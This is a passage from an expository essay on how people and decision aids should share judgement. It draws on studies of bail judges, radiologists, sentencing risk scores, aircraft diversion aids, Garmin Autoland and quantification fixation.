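In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) applied this idea to bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, who decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. The details here come from the 2023 working paper, whose main results match those of the published version. The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020, so the judges were using an older kind of decision aid. The software added up points for facts such as age and previous arrests, and recommended detaining the riskiest 16% of defendants.

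Judges were free to disagree with the software. They detained 12% of the defendants it would have released and released 54% of those it would have detained.

A lenient judge will naturally release some riskier people, which is a difference in policy and not in skill. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the software at the same release rate:

$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

Here $M_j$ is the share of the defendants released by judge $j$ who missed a court date or were arrested again. $M_{s(j)}$ is the share who would have done so if the court had released the same proportion of defendants strictly in order of their scores. If $\Delta_j$ is positive, the judge's overrides made the decisions less accurate.

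Selective labels make $M_{s(j)}$ hard to estimate, because judges had detained some of the people the software would have released. For each possible cut-off, the researchers took the defendants with scores below it and plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the share of those defendants the judge had released. Some judges had released nearly all of them, so the researchers could extend the line to 100% to estimate what would have happened if everyone below the cut-off had been released. Without this step, anywhere from 0% to 98% of the judges could have been worse than the software, depending on what one assumes about the detained defendants.

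The researchers estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the software. About 69% did worse than a random draw would have, though that figure has a wide margin of error. On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The judges chose whom to detain so poorly that 15.9% of the defendants they released got into trouble, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the court had released everybody.

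False broken legs explain part of this. According to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, weaker judges became stricter with unrelated defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent felony while on release. Their release rate fell by about 12 percentage points within two work periods, while the stronger judges' rate barely moved. Weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little.

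The remaining 10% of judges beat the software, and judges who did well in the first half of the period tended to do well in the second. The stronger judges had no more experience than the others, though former police officers were less likely to be among them. In a survey, the stronger judges said they paid more attention to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while weaker ones put more weight on demographic factors such as race. Some soft factors therefore carried useful information, and a minority of judges seem to have known which ones.

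That description is only suggestive, because Angelova and colleagues could not measure individual judges precisely. They counted a judge as "high-skill" if the estimated probability of doing worse than the software was below 90%, so a judge who probably did worse could still be counted as high-skill.

The study is also a weak test of what people can learn face to face. The judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing. The hearing took place by video, usually lasted less than five minutes and rarely included a question to the defendant. A loan officer who spends an hour with a family has a better chance of finding something the score missed.

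Telling judges to override less often would not necessarily help. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a vote, judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, and after the vote the judges went back to their old habits. A court that wants to improve its decisions needs to know which judges make good overrides, and it can't learn that by counting overrides.

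### Hiring managers and radiologists

A study of hiring by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) supports the same conclusion as the bail study. It covered 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could ignore the rating. Workers stayed in their jobs about 15% longer once a firm had the test. Managers who often overruled the ratings made worse hires than managers who followed them.

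Length of stay is a narrow measure that might miss the value of choosing people for their kindness to customers. The study also doesn't compare each exception with a marginal hire. But it does suggest that managers who made many exceptions were not simply better informed.

Findings in medicine are more mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which most departures from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, had no measurable justification. They also cite work showing that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medication less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

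The clearest evidence that people can use information a machine lacks comes from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. They varied what the radiologists could see besides the image:

| | No AI prediction | AI prediction |
|---|---|---|
| **No patient history** | X-ray only | X-ray and prediction |
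| **Patient history** | X-ray and history | X-ray, history and prediction |

The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. This information can clarify an ambiguous image. For example, a cloudy patch on the lung may be pus from pneumonia, but cancer becomes more likely if the patient has no cough.

Five experienced chest radiologists had assessed every patient, and the researchers used their average opinion as the standard. This avoids the selective-labels problem, because every case has a reference answer whether or not anyone would have ordered more tests. However, accuracy here means agreement with the panel, which could be wrong.

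The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The history still helped them, reducing their average distance from the panel's verdict by 4%. Accuracy here is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The AI scored 0.85, while a statistical combination of its predictions with the judgements of radiologists who had seen the history scored 0.88, which shows that the radiologists knew something the AI did not.

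The radiologists did not achieve that gain themselves. On average, seeing the AI's prediction did not change their accuracy. They gave the prediction too little weight. They also treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray, and this kind of double counting also produces false broken legs.

The patient's history is a soft factor here only because the AI had no access to it. The history includes facts, such as a cough, but the software in this 2019 experiment could read only images. The researchers explain that privacy rules make patients' records hard to obtain for training. If a hospital gave the records to a newer system, its radiologists' advantage might shrink or disappear. The result therefore supports leaving a factor to people only while the AI lacks the data.

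Airlines would probably have to use a panel too. Nearly every diversion ends in a safe landing, so there are far too few accidents to show whether crews who favour a familiar airport choose well. Experienced captains could rate choices made in a simulator, without knowing whether the crew or the aid had made them.

### When the person has a different aim

All these tests assume that the person wants the outcome the formula predicts. In Virginia's criminal courts, that assumption failed.

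In 2002 the state began using a risk score throughout its courts when sentencing people for drug offences, theft and fraud. The score predicted who would be convicted of another felony within three years, and recommended alternatives to jail or prison for roughly the 25% of offenders with the lowest risk. Judges still made the final decision. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges responded to the score, but detected no gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment.

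In the 2019 draft of the study, offenders just on the low-risk side of the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those just on the other side. But fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative received one, which shows how much discretion remained.

The most revealing departures concerned age. Young people reoffend more, so youth raised the risk score. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider young offenders less to blame. The study's 2023 *Online Appendix* reports that young offenders received sentences about 23% shorter than older offenders with the same score and the same recommended sentence under the state's guidelines, after adjusting for differences between judges.

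According to the 2019 draft, introducing the score raised young offenders' chance of being locked up by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points.

An override test would count much of this leniency as error, because the young offenders whom judges spared would reoffend more often than older people at the margin, just as the loan officers' borrowers defaulted more often in the version with 15 defaults. But a judge may know that a 19-year-old is likely to steal again and still think that he deserves less time in prison. Reconviction figures can show how many more reconvictions result from that leniency, but not that it is a mistake, because the judge was not trying only to minimise reconvictions.

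In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, Slobogin and Stevenson (2018) point out that youth reduces blame but increases risk, and that a judge who relies on a risk score may never balance the two. A "high risk" label does not show that much of the risk comes from the offender's age. A decision aid could show how many points came from age, so that the judge can decide whether to count them.

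Stevenson and Doleac suspected that bail judges are also reluctant to jail young people. If so, earlier research mistook some of this leniency for bad prediction. Angelova and colleagues address this concern fairly well for the city they studied. The law there lets bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar when the researchers separately analyzed defendants of different ages, races and levels of education. They agree that sentencing is different, because judges may pursue several aims at once.

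Some departures from a score do not deserve this defence. In the same comparison from Virginia, Black offenders received sentences about 12% longer than other offenders with the same score and guideline sentence. Reconviction figures cannot show that this departure is wrong, just as they cannot show that leniency towards the young is wrong. People have to judge the aims of a departure, and a legislature or an appeal court can accept youth as a reason for one and reject race.

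The formula's accuracy also matters. On the scale where the radiology software scored 0.85, Virginia's risk score reached only 0.58, and a machine-learning version that Stevenson and Doleac built with much more data reached 0.59. When a score is this close to guesswork, a judge who departs from it to pursue another aim loses little predictive accuracy.

A bank can tell the two kinds of override apart by asking officers to record, before the loan is paid out, whether they expect the applicant to repay or think the bank should accept the extra risk. In the earlier example of 50 overrides with 15 defaults, suppose officers approved 30 applicants because they expected repayment and 20 because the family would have lost its home if refused. If 3 of the 30 and 12 of the 20 default, the officers' predictions of repayment were about as good as the bank could hope for, and the board now knows how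 often the loans made out of leniency default. It can then decide how many such loans to make, and whether they help these families at all when most cannot repay.

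## Ways to combine a person's judgement with a machine's score

A designer can ask a loan officer only for the information the software lacks, rather than let her override its score. An override replaces the whole result, even if she knows something new about only one criterion. She may be right that an applicant's new job makes default less likely, but she also has to judge how much the debts and missed payments should count, which formulas usually do better.

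### Collecting information and combining it

In his 1966 review, Jack Sawyer separated collecting information from combining it. Pederson explains in *A Test of Sawyer's Model for the Comparison of Predictive Methods* (1974) that Paul Meehl had classified prediction methods only by how they combine data. Sawyer's scheme also classifies them by where the data come from, and a person's rating can be an input to a formula. The table shows four of his methods, with invented examples from a bank. "Clinical" here means "by human judgement".

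| Sawyer's name | Source of the information | Who or what combines it | At a bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure clinical | People | People | An officer interviews the applicant and decides |
| Trait ratings | People | A formula | An officer rates the applicant on several points and software adds up the ratings |
| Pure statistical | Tests and records | A formula | Software scores the bank statements |
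| Mechanical composite | Both | A formula | Software combines the bank statements with the officer's ratings |

The last three use *mechanical combination*, which means that a fixed formula, rather than a person, combines the criteria into one result. Only one of the three excludes people's impressions.

*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn in which pathologists examined biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, which then had no effective treatment. They rated each slide on nine features they thought relevant, and also rated its overall severity. The overall ratings had very little to do with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the nine separate ratings modestly predicted survival.

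The pathologists had evidently seen something useful in the slides but lost it when they formed an overall judgement. The formula still depended on them because they supplied all nine of its inputs.

It isn't always clear where collecting ends and combining begins, as Dawes and his co-authors concede. A captain who rates her familiarity with an airport has already combined how many times she has landed there with how recently. If the aid asked her to rate the airport's "overall suitability", she would be doing all the combining meant for the formula. Each rating should therefore be narrow enough for two captains to agree on what it covers.

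Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony recommend a similar discipline, the Mediating Assessments Protocol, for decisions that have no formula, such as whether to buy a competitor. They based it on research into job interviews, according to *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2019). In most companies, interviewers gather impressions of a candidate and then reach one overall conclusion. Under the protocol, people first divide the decision into separate assessments. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein write in *The Mediating Assessments Protocol* that people should compare the case with similar ones where possible, keep the assessments as independent of each other as they can, and review each one separately when they meet to decide.

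Kahneman told an interviewer that one purpose of the protocol was "basically to delay intuition", the NZ Herald reported. The protocol therefore structures how people collect information but still leaves them to combine it at the end. A board has time for this, but a crew with a failed engine does not. The crew could, however, rate its familiarity with every likely alternative airport before take-off, since that won't change during the flight.

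Designers can build at least five arrangements from these parts, ranging from an aid that only reports facts to one that acts alone.

### Letting the operator decide from the facts

Pilot C8 wanted the aid to report facts and the crew to do everything else. This arrangement works best for surprises because the operator can consider any factor. Nobody has to set a weight in advance, and it is clear who made the decision.

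The drawback is that people have to do the combining. In a 1976 study that Dawes and colleagues describe, loan officers looked at financial information about 60 firms and predicted which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. They were right 74% of the time, while a formula was right 82%. The officers had only figures, so the comparison is weak evidence about cases in which they could have talked to the firm's owner.

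An aid that only reports facts is easiest to defend when there are few options, or when the choice depends on values that nobody has the authority to weight. Even then, the operator can assess each soft factor separately before choosing, as in Kahneman's protocol. A loan officer might write down how convincing she finds an applicant's explanation for a missed payment before she looks at the rest of the file, so that a high income doesn't make the explanation sound better.

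### Letting the operator rate and a formula combine

Einhorn's result is the main argument for asking the operator to rate the soft factor and leaving the combination to a formula. Another argument comes from intensive care. Dawes and colleagues mention a 1989 study in which a specialist who had examined the patients made better predictions than a scoring system called APACHE-II. But the specialist had more information than the formula, and Dawes and colleagues point out that a formula might have done as well or better if it had included the specialist's observations. A later version of the system beat doctors at predicting which patients would survive to leave hospital.

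This arrangement also fits laws such as Finland's, which lets a computer issue a decision once a person has assessed the points that need judgement. And it leaves a more useful record than a bare refusal, because a reviewer who sees that an officer rated a family's hardship at 2 out of 10 can ask why.

However, a fixed set of ratings may leave out unexpected facts, such as an officer's discovery that an applicant has just won a large legal settlement. The operator therefore still needs some way to report a real broken leg. Operators can also adjust their ratings to get the result they want. A captain who has already decided on an airport, and can see how each rating changes the ranking, may rate her familiarity with it generously. The aid should therefore collect the ratings before it displays the scores.

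The hardest problem is deciding how much weight to give each factor. Einhorn could derive his weights from the patients' survival times. Airlines have too few accidents to derive a weight for familiarity this way, and no outcome can show how much a family's hardship should count.

### How a small weight can settle the choice

Suppose a crew has to choose between airports A and B. The aid gives each airport a subscore from 0 to 1 on three measured criteria, which the airline has weighted.

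| Criterion | Weight | Airport A | Airport B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswind | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Runway | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Flying time | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| **Weighted total** | | **0.80** | **0.75** |

A leads because it is much closer. But the crew knows B well and hardly knows A, so the captain rates familiarity at 0.8 for B and 0.2 for A. If familiarity has a weight of $w$, the other weights have to shrink by a factor of $1-w$ so that they all still add up to 1:

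$$S(A) = 0.80(1-w) + 0.2w, \qquad S(B) = 0.75(1-w) + 0.8w$$

A still wins at a weight of 5%, by 0.770 to about 0.753, but B wins at 10%, by 0.755 to 0.740. The two tie when $w$ is about 7.7%.

An engineer who chose 5% instead of 10% therefore decided that this crew would go to A, perhaps years before the flight and without ever meeting a pilot who knew either airport. Even a small weight can determine the result. Equal weights don't avoid this problem, although researchers sometimes use them when they have too little data to estimate better ones. With four criteria, familiarity would count for 25%, and B would win by 0.75 to 0.65.

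The same calculation works for any two options. Let $D$ be A's lead on the measured criteria and $G$ be B's lead on the soft factor. The *break-even weight*, at which the two options tie, is

$$w^* = \frac{D}{D+G}$$

Here $D$ is 0.05 and $G$ is 0.6, which gives 0.05/0.65, or about 0.077. If A had led by 0.30 on the measured criteria, B would have won only if familiarity counted for more than a third of the total, so A would have won with familiarity at either 5% or 10%.

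A break-even weight also means that the operator doesn't have to choose an exact one. Few captains could say whether familiarity deserves 12% or 17% of a decision. But if the aid shows that A is ahead unless familiarity counts for more than about 8%, a captain may be quite sure that it does when she faces a night landing among mountains, and quite sure that it doesn't when she is choosing between two large airports on a clear day.

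Minutes may be easier to think about than percentages. Suppose each extra minute in the air lowers the flying-time subscore by 0.02. B is then 20 minutes further away than A, and its better wind and runway make up for about 12 of those minutes. The captain only has to decide whether knowing B is worth the other eight minutes, which she can do without rating her familiarity or giving it a weight.

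Those eight minutes depend on the airline's other weights. If the airline moved 0.1 of the weight from flying time to crosswind, A and B would tie at 0.79, and even a slight preference for the familiar airport would be enough to put B ahead. An aid that shows a break-even figure should also include how much it changes under other reasonable weights, or the crew will trust the figure too much.

As with the rubric for whole tasks, adding up scores can hide a decisive objection. The aid should therefore first remove any airport whose runway is too short to stop on, then rank the rest.

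### Setting limits and weights in advance

People can also make the judgement once, for a whole class of cases, and let software apply it, as when a bank's board sets a minimum income. Applicants can then learn the rule before they apply.

The psychology department at the University of Oregon tried this with graduate admissions. Robyn Dawes found that a simple cut-off based on grades and test scores would have removed 55% of the applicants the admissions committee had rejected, without removing anyone it had accepted. Before relying on the cut-off, he tested it by telling his colleagues that they would see only applicants who had passed, while secretly including people who had failed but seemed to have some special strength. Nobody noticed, and the committee rated none of them highly enough to have any chance of admission. According to Dawes and colleagues, this was because for every such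 applicant there was one above the cut-off with a comparable strength.

The department later told potential applicants the cut-off score and the chance of admission at each score above it. Some people called this dehumanising. The professors thought it was more honest than letting people with no chance pay the $25 application fee.

Dawes's method is a good way to find out whether a limit excludes people the operators would have wanted. A bank could do the same with a few applicants below its minimum income. But the method checks only whether the limit agrees with the committee. If the committee had been wrong about applicants with low test scores, the cut-off would have repeated the error and the method would not have revealed it.

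Limits and weights set in advance also suit context-dependent factors badly, unless designers can foresee the situations and prepare a set of weights for each. People could also agree on a range for a weight instead of a single number. Suppose an airline's captains accept that familiarity should count for between 5% and 15%. If the break-even weight lies outside that range, the same airport wins at every weight within it, and the aid can recommend that airport. In the example, the break-even weight of 7.7% lies inside the range, so the aid would return the choice to the crew.

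### Adjusting only for what the aid lacks

Many aids display a score and let the operator change it freely, but in the few studies that Dawes and colleagues found, people who tried to improve on a formula did worse than the formula alone.

In one of those studies, participants had to say which baseball players had won an annual award. The researchers told them, correctly, that the candidate whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Anyone who always followed that rule would have got 14 answers right. On average, people who knew a lot about baseball and people who knew little both scored lower than that, and the experts did worse than the others. The experts apparently used the rule less often.

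Asking people how far to adjust a machine's forecast for factors missing from its data may work better than asking for their own forecast. Suppose a shop's software predicts sales of 100 umbrellas next week. The manager knows that a nearby festival will add about 30, but the software has no data on festivals. If someone asks for her own forecast, she may put ordinary sales at 85, add the 30 and answer 115. A developer who feeds that number into the software can't separate her error about ordinary sales from her good estimate of the festival's effect. If someone asks her only for the adjustment, she will answer 30, and the result will be 130.

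Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, call her second answer a *private information adjustment*. They proved, in a simplified model, that asking for this adjustment gives more accurate predictions than asking for a forecast if people make random errors. The advantage grows with the errors people make about data the software already uses, but shrinks with the errors they make about their private information, because a wild guess about the festival helps little whether she gives it as an adjustment or as part of a forecast. For a perfectly consistent forecaster, the two questions would work equally well. Experiments with students and paid online workers supported these predictions.

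In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) studied how people use a prediction they can override. Participants in an online experiment saw software's predictions of demand for 20 products and made their own forecasts. They tended to average their own forecast with the software's, and gave the software's about the same weight every time, whether or not they had information it lacked. The researchers call this *naive advice-weighting*.

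At the shop, a manager who always splits the difference will settle on about 108 umbrellas in the week of the festival, when about 130 would be right, and about 93 in an ordinary week, when the software's 100 would have been better. She relies on the software too much when she has extra information and too little otherwise. In the experiment, this habit raised the prediction error by between 20% and 61%.

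A fixed average can be reasonable. Blattberg and Hoch, whom Dawes and colleagues quote, concluded in 1990 that business forecasts should be "50% model and 50% manager" because the managers had inside information. But Balakrishnan and colleagues found two ways to do better. In a second experiment, they told participants which features the software used, but not how it used them, and the error fell by 25%. In a third, they encouraged participants to stop averaging and use only their private information to decide how far to depart from the prediction, which reduced the error by 34%.

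These remedies would be easy to build into a lender's software. The screen could state that the score already includes income, debts and missed payments, then prompt the officer for any other information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to list what the score already includes. In its model, whether advice helps depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows. The paper also examines *correlation neglect*, the kind of double counting the radiologists did.

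The bank can also check whether an officer has private information worth asking for. Alur, Raghavan and Shah, in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, propose using experts to distinguish between cases that look the same to an algorithm. The bank could take groups of borrowers whose records its software cannot tell apart and see whether those the officer rated higher repaid more often. If so, she must be drawing on something the software doesn't use.

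Allowing some adjustment may also make operators more willing to use an aid at all. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) state this finding in the subtitle of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, which reads in part "People will Use Imperfect Algorithms If They Can (Even Slightly) Modify Them".

These methods work much better for missing facts than for disputes about values. The manager will know by the end of the week whether 30 umbrellas was roughly right. But if a loan officer adds 30 points to a score because a family would otherwise lose its home, no result will ever show whether 30 was the right number. The officer should leave the predicted risk unchanged and record that she made the loan out of leniency.

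### When the aid acts alone

Sometimes an aid has to assess every criterion because no person can. Garmin, a maker of aircraft electronics, designed its Emergency Autoland system for small aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself. It then chooses an airport, flies there, lands and shuts down the engines.

Autoland uses a scoring method much like the one in the airport example. According to Twin & Turbine's *Garmin Autoland*, written when the system came out, the software weights the criteria, ranks the airports and picks the most suitable in under a second. The table combines that account with EASA's *Emergency Autoland* and the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, a notice from the US aviation regulator about the first three aircraft types to have the system.

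| Role in the choice | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Required | A published GPS approach; a runway that meets the minimum for the aircraft type |
| Considered | Distance, fuel, wind, weather, runway length and width, terrain, whether the airport has a control tower, how busy its airspace is |
| Not checked | Notices of closed or shortened runways, reports of poor braking, people or equipment on the runway |

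Nearly all of these are hard facts, but people made the judgements about them beforehand. The aircraft's manufacturer sets the weights. For its M600, Piper asked for a runway of at least 5,000 feet and accepted 4,500 if there was no alternative. Garmin's test pilots reviewed the software's choices until they agreed with them.

Pilot B2 wanted an aid that knows when to exceed a limit. The software can do something like this when the aircraft is already in heavier rain than its limit allows, because the engineers foresaw that situation. It relaxes the limit and continues, but still steers around heavy rain ahead.

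Familiarity with the airport is not a factor, which makes sense if no pilot is flying. Distance to a hospital might matter a good deal to an unconscious pilot, but none of these accounts mentions it. EASA does, however, present its list as incomplete.

Autoland made its first emergency landing on 20 December 2025, with two conscious pilots on board. The Air Current, an aviation news site, reports that they were flying a King Air without passengers from Aspen, Colorado, when it lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and the emergency systems engaged automatically. Autoland chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and broadcast that the pilots were incapacitated. The crew decided to leave Autoland engaged, and the plane landed safely. Their company cited "the complexity of the specific situation". Ryan reports in *Garmin Autoland Activation Was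 Crew Decision* that the company blamed the automated messages for early news that the pilots had been unable to fly.

The FAA notice explains how such a message can be wrong. After an emergency descent, the system checks whether the pilot responds and takes over if there is no input. A missing response suggests incapacity, but a conscious pilot who is busy with an oxygen mask might not respond either.

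It is hard to tell from one good landing whether the crew chose well. If they had left the system on, it would have kept flying the plane even if their oxygen had failed. But Garmin had certified it for flights where no pilot was able to fly. Phil Straub, a Garmin executive, told The Air Current that a flight that loses its crew has little chance of ending well. On that basis, regulators accepted lower standards of reliability than they require of automatic landing systems on airliners. A system can therefore be far better than an unconscious pilot and still be worse than two conscious ones. The flight manual limited the system's use to emergencies caused by incapacitation, although a pilot may depart from any rule as far as an emergency requires.

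The pilots also had few ways to contribute. They could disconnect Autoland and fly the aircraft themselves, but a recording suggests that they could not change radio frequency without cancelling it. The system also could not break off a landing and try again, which the manual did not mention. If the pilots had learned that a snowplough was on the runway, they would have had to take over completely at a bad moment. The Air Current concludes that people would almost certainly have blamed them for a crash, whether or not they had the information to supervise the system. An aid for absent operators should therefore also let an operator who turns out to be present give it a single fact.

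Organisations may also want an aid to act alone when people are available but add little. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied fact-checking and found that the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases this way.

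Automating the cases where an AI is confident and leaving the rest to people works well when accuracy is all that matters and the AI has the relevant data. But the AI's confidence covers only the criteria it assesses. A lender's software may estimate a 99% chance that a family will repay a loan, yet have no information about what the children will go without. A bank that automated its confident cases would approve that loan before anyone had asked about the children.

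## How factors outside the system get overlooked, and how to prevent it

Keeping a loan officer in the process does not guarantee that anyone will ask about the children. People who use a decision aid may stop looking for what it leaves out, even when they know it is incomplete. The flight-simulator experiment that included pilots C8 and B2 shows this unusually clearly, because the participants were professionals and the missing fact was ordinary.

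### Hamburg closes

Zhang and colleagues gave the pilots a tablet with a map and a table of nearby airports. The table listed the runway, weather, flying time and remaining fuel for each one. There were four versions, and eight pilots used each:

- *No AI*: the map and the table only.
- *Recommendations*: once the pilot selected the type of emergency, the software ranked the airports and marked up to three as recommended. Yellow and red cells showed where an airport barely met a criterion or missed it.
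- *Hints*: yellow and red cells marked possible problems from normal flight onwards, but the software never recommended an airport.
- *Both*: hints during normal flight, then recommendations in an emergency.

Every pilot faced the same three emergencies in the same order. In the first, an engine failed during the climb out of Geneva. The aid recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, which was a good choice, and 30 of the 32 pilots chose it. In the second, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the aid recommended Casablanca. Four other pilots had said beforehand that they would rather stay in Europe, so the researchers expected some resistance. But Casablanca was about ten minutes closer than Faro in Portugal, and 31 pilots chose it. Nearly all the pilots without AI also chose Casablanca, so the aid seems to have made no difference.

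The third flight was about an hour from Hamburg when a power cut closed the airport. The aid recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, which has good ground connections to Hamburg. But all the other flights bound for Hamburg also needed somewhere to land, and in the real event behind this scenario they had filled Hanover. The aid had no data on traffic. The researchers had told the pilots that the AI used only the data in the table, and had encouraged them to consider whatever they would on a real flight.

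*Over-reliance* means following an aid when one's own knowledge should have led to a different choice. The researchers counted pilots as over-reliant if they chose Hanover without considering traffic. Pilots who said they would ask air traffic control about traffic learned that Hanover was running out of room.

| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Avoided Hanover because of traffic |
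|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Hints | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Pilots made the mistake six times as often with AI recommendations as without AI. If chance alone were at work, a difference at least this large in the predicted direction would have a probability of 0.02 (Fisher's exact test). But the 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.92 to 39, so the true effect could be anything from almost nothing to very large. The interval includes "no effect" even though the test was significant, because the interval relies on an approximation that works poorly for groups of eight. If one more pilot without AI had made the mistake, the test would have given about 0.07, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

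The increases with hints (p = 0.14) and with both (p = 0.28) were not statistically significant. The experiment also does not show that hints are safer than recommendations, since a direct comparison of those two groups gives a p-value of about 0.30.

The last column of the table also shows that two of the pilots without AI avoided Hanover because Berlin was closer. They did well partly because Berlin looked attractive to them, not because they had thought about traffic.

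Other features of the study could have biased the result in either direction. Thirty of the 32 pilots were first officers, all 32 came from four German airlines, and each flew alone. A real airliner has a second pilot, who might have mentioned the traffic. But each session lasted only about 90 minutes, and a crew that has received good recommendations for years may be less likely to question one. Zhang and Reicherts (2025) report in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* that in their group's earlier research, over-reliance grew with repeated use, even when people used the aid only briefly each time, and was much worse in difficult decisions.

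According to the researchers, recommendations make people reason backwards. A pilot given "Hanover" looks in the table for problems with Hanover, but won't find traffic there because the table has no column for it. Starting from the situation instead may lead a pilot to ask where all the other Hamburg flights are going. Of the eight pilots who received recommendations, three set them aside and worked out their own options first. Only two of the eight thought of the traffic, and both were among those three.

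### A red cell for a damp runway

Colour also influenced the pilots. Some airports, including Berlin, had slightly wet runways with "medium to good" braking, and the software coloured those cells red. Pilots without AI either called this harmless or did not mention it. Many of the pilots who saw the red cells also thought the runways were fine, but found the colour hard to ignore. C8, who wanted an aid limited to hard facts, said that red intuitively "doesn't look so good" and that she had looked at Hanover a little more because of it.

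Colouring the braking report red in effect set a limit, which made the missing traffic data more harmful because Berlin looked worse than it was while Hanover had no visible fault. An aid can therefore influence people's decisions without recommending anything.

### Missing facts and soft factors

The number of aircraft heading for Hanover is a hard fact. Air traffic control knew it, and pilots didn't need to weigh any values to see why it mattered. Pilots overlooked it because it was outside the system, not because it was a soft factor.

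| | In the aid | Outside the aid |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard fact** | Fuel on arrival | Traffic at Hanover |
| **Soft factor** | How wet a runway must be before its cell turns red | How much to favour an airport the crew knows |

Suppose an airline adopts C8's division and tells its crews that the aid handles the facts and they handle the judgement. That instruction is right about fuel and familiarity but wrong about the other two cells. Crews would assume the aid had all the facts and not look for the traffic. They would also treat the red cell as a fact, although it reflects a judgement somebody made at a desk.

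A designer should therefore keep two lists, one of soft factors and one of factors the aid has no data on. Some items on the second list may need only a data feed. With a feed from air traffic control, for example, the aid could handle traffic as it handles wind.

### Numbers outweigh words

Even a factor that appears on the screen may count for too little if it is described in words while everything else has a number. *Does counting change what counts?* (Linda Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) calls this *quantification fixation* and reports 21 preregistered experiments with more than 23,000 participants. In a typical experiment, participants chose between two options that were each better in one respect, and the researchers randomly varied which respect appeared as a number.

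For example, 1,000 people chose between a five-star hotel at $400 a night and a three-star hotel at $100. The expensive hotel was chosen by 51.6% when the rating was a number and the price was a row of dollar signs, but by 33.0% when the price was a number and the rating was a row of stars.

People gave less weight to a factor described in words, even when the words were as precise as numbers. The researchers tested this because dollar signs are vaguer than prices, so people might have been ignoring them as poor information. The test offered a choice between two conference venues, with a key showing exactly which score each word stood for ("excellent" was 5, "moderate" was 3). The better-connected venue won 78.0% of the votes when connectedness was a number and 60.8% when it was a word.

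Another experiment, in which two thousand people chose which of two software engineers to promote, showed which way the preference had moved. One engineer was more likely to advance through the ranks, and the other was more likely to stay with the company.

| What appeared as a number | Share who promoted the engineer more likely to advance |
|---|---|
| Neither | 32.7% |
| Both | 27.9% |
| Only the chance of advancing | 44.2% |
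| Only the chance of staying | 21.8% |

Putting one criterion in numbers and the other in words changed the choice. Using numbers did not in itself change it, since the first two rows do not differ significantly.

The main cause seems to be that numbers are easier to compare. The effect weakened when the researchers replaced simple scores such as 25/100 and 75/100 with awkward ones such as 23/92 and 51/68. Participants in a follow-up rated a criterion as no more important when it was given as a number, which suggests that they didn't take the number as a sign of importance. People who felt comfortable with numbers were more prone to the effect, so it may be a particular problem for pilots and loan officers.

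Favouring a factor because it is expressed as a number can also cost money. In one experiment, participants hired a worker and earned a bonus for each trivia question the worker answered correctly. The candidates' scores in a maths game predicted their trivia results better than their scores in a game about angles. Participants earned 6% less when the angles score, rather than the maths score, was shown as a number.

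Most participants were members of the public who made one choice online, and none of these experiments involved a decision aid or a trained operator. Experience might reduce the effect. But it appeared in 20 of the 21 experiments (the other one tested an explanation), and the conditions that produce it are common in decision aids. For example, a loan officer's screen might show "default risk 9%" next to "hardship: severe". She can see at once that 9% is three points below the bank's limit of 12%, but she can't calculate a similar difference for the hardship rating.

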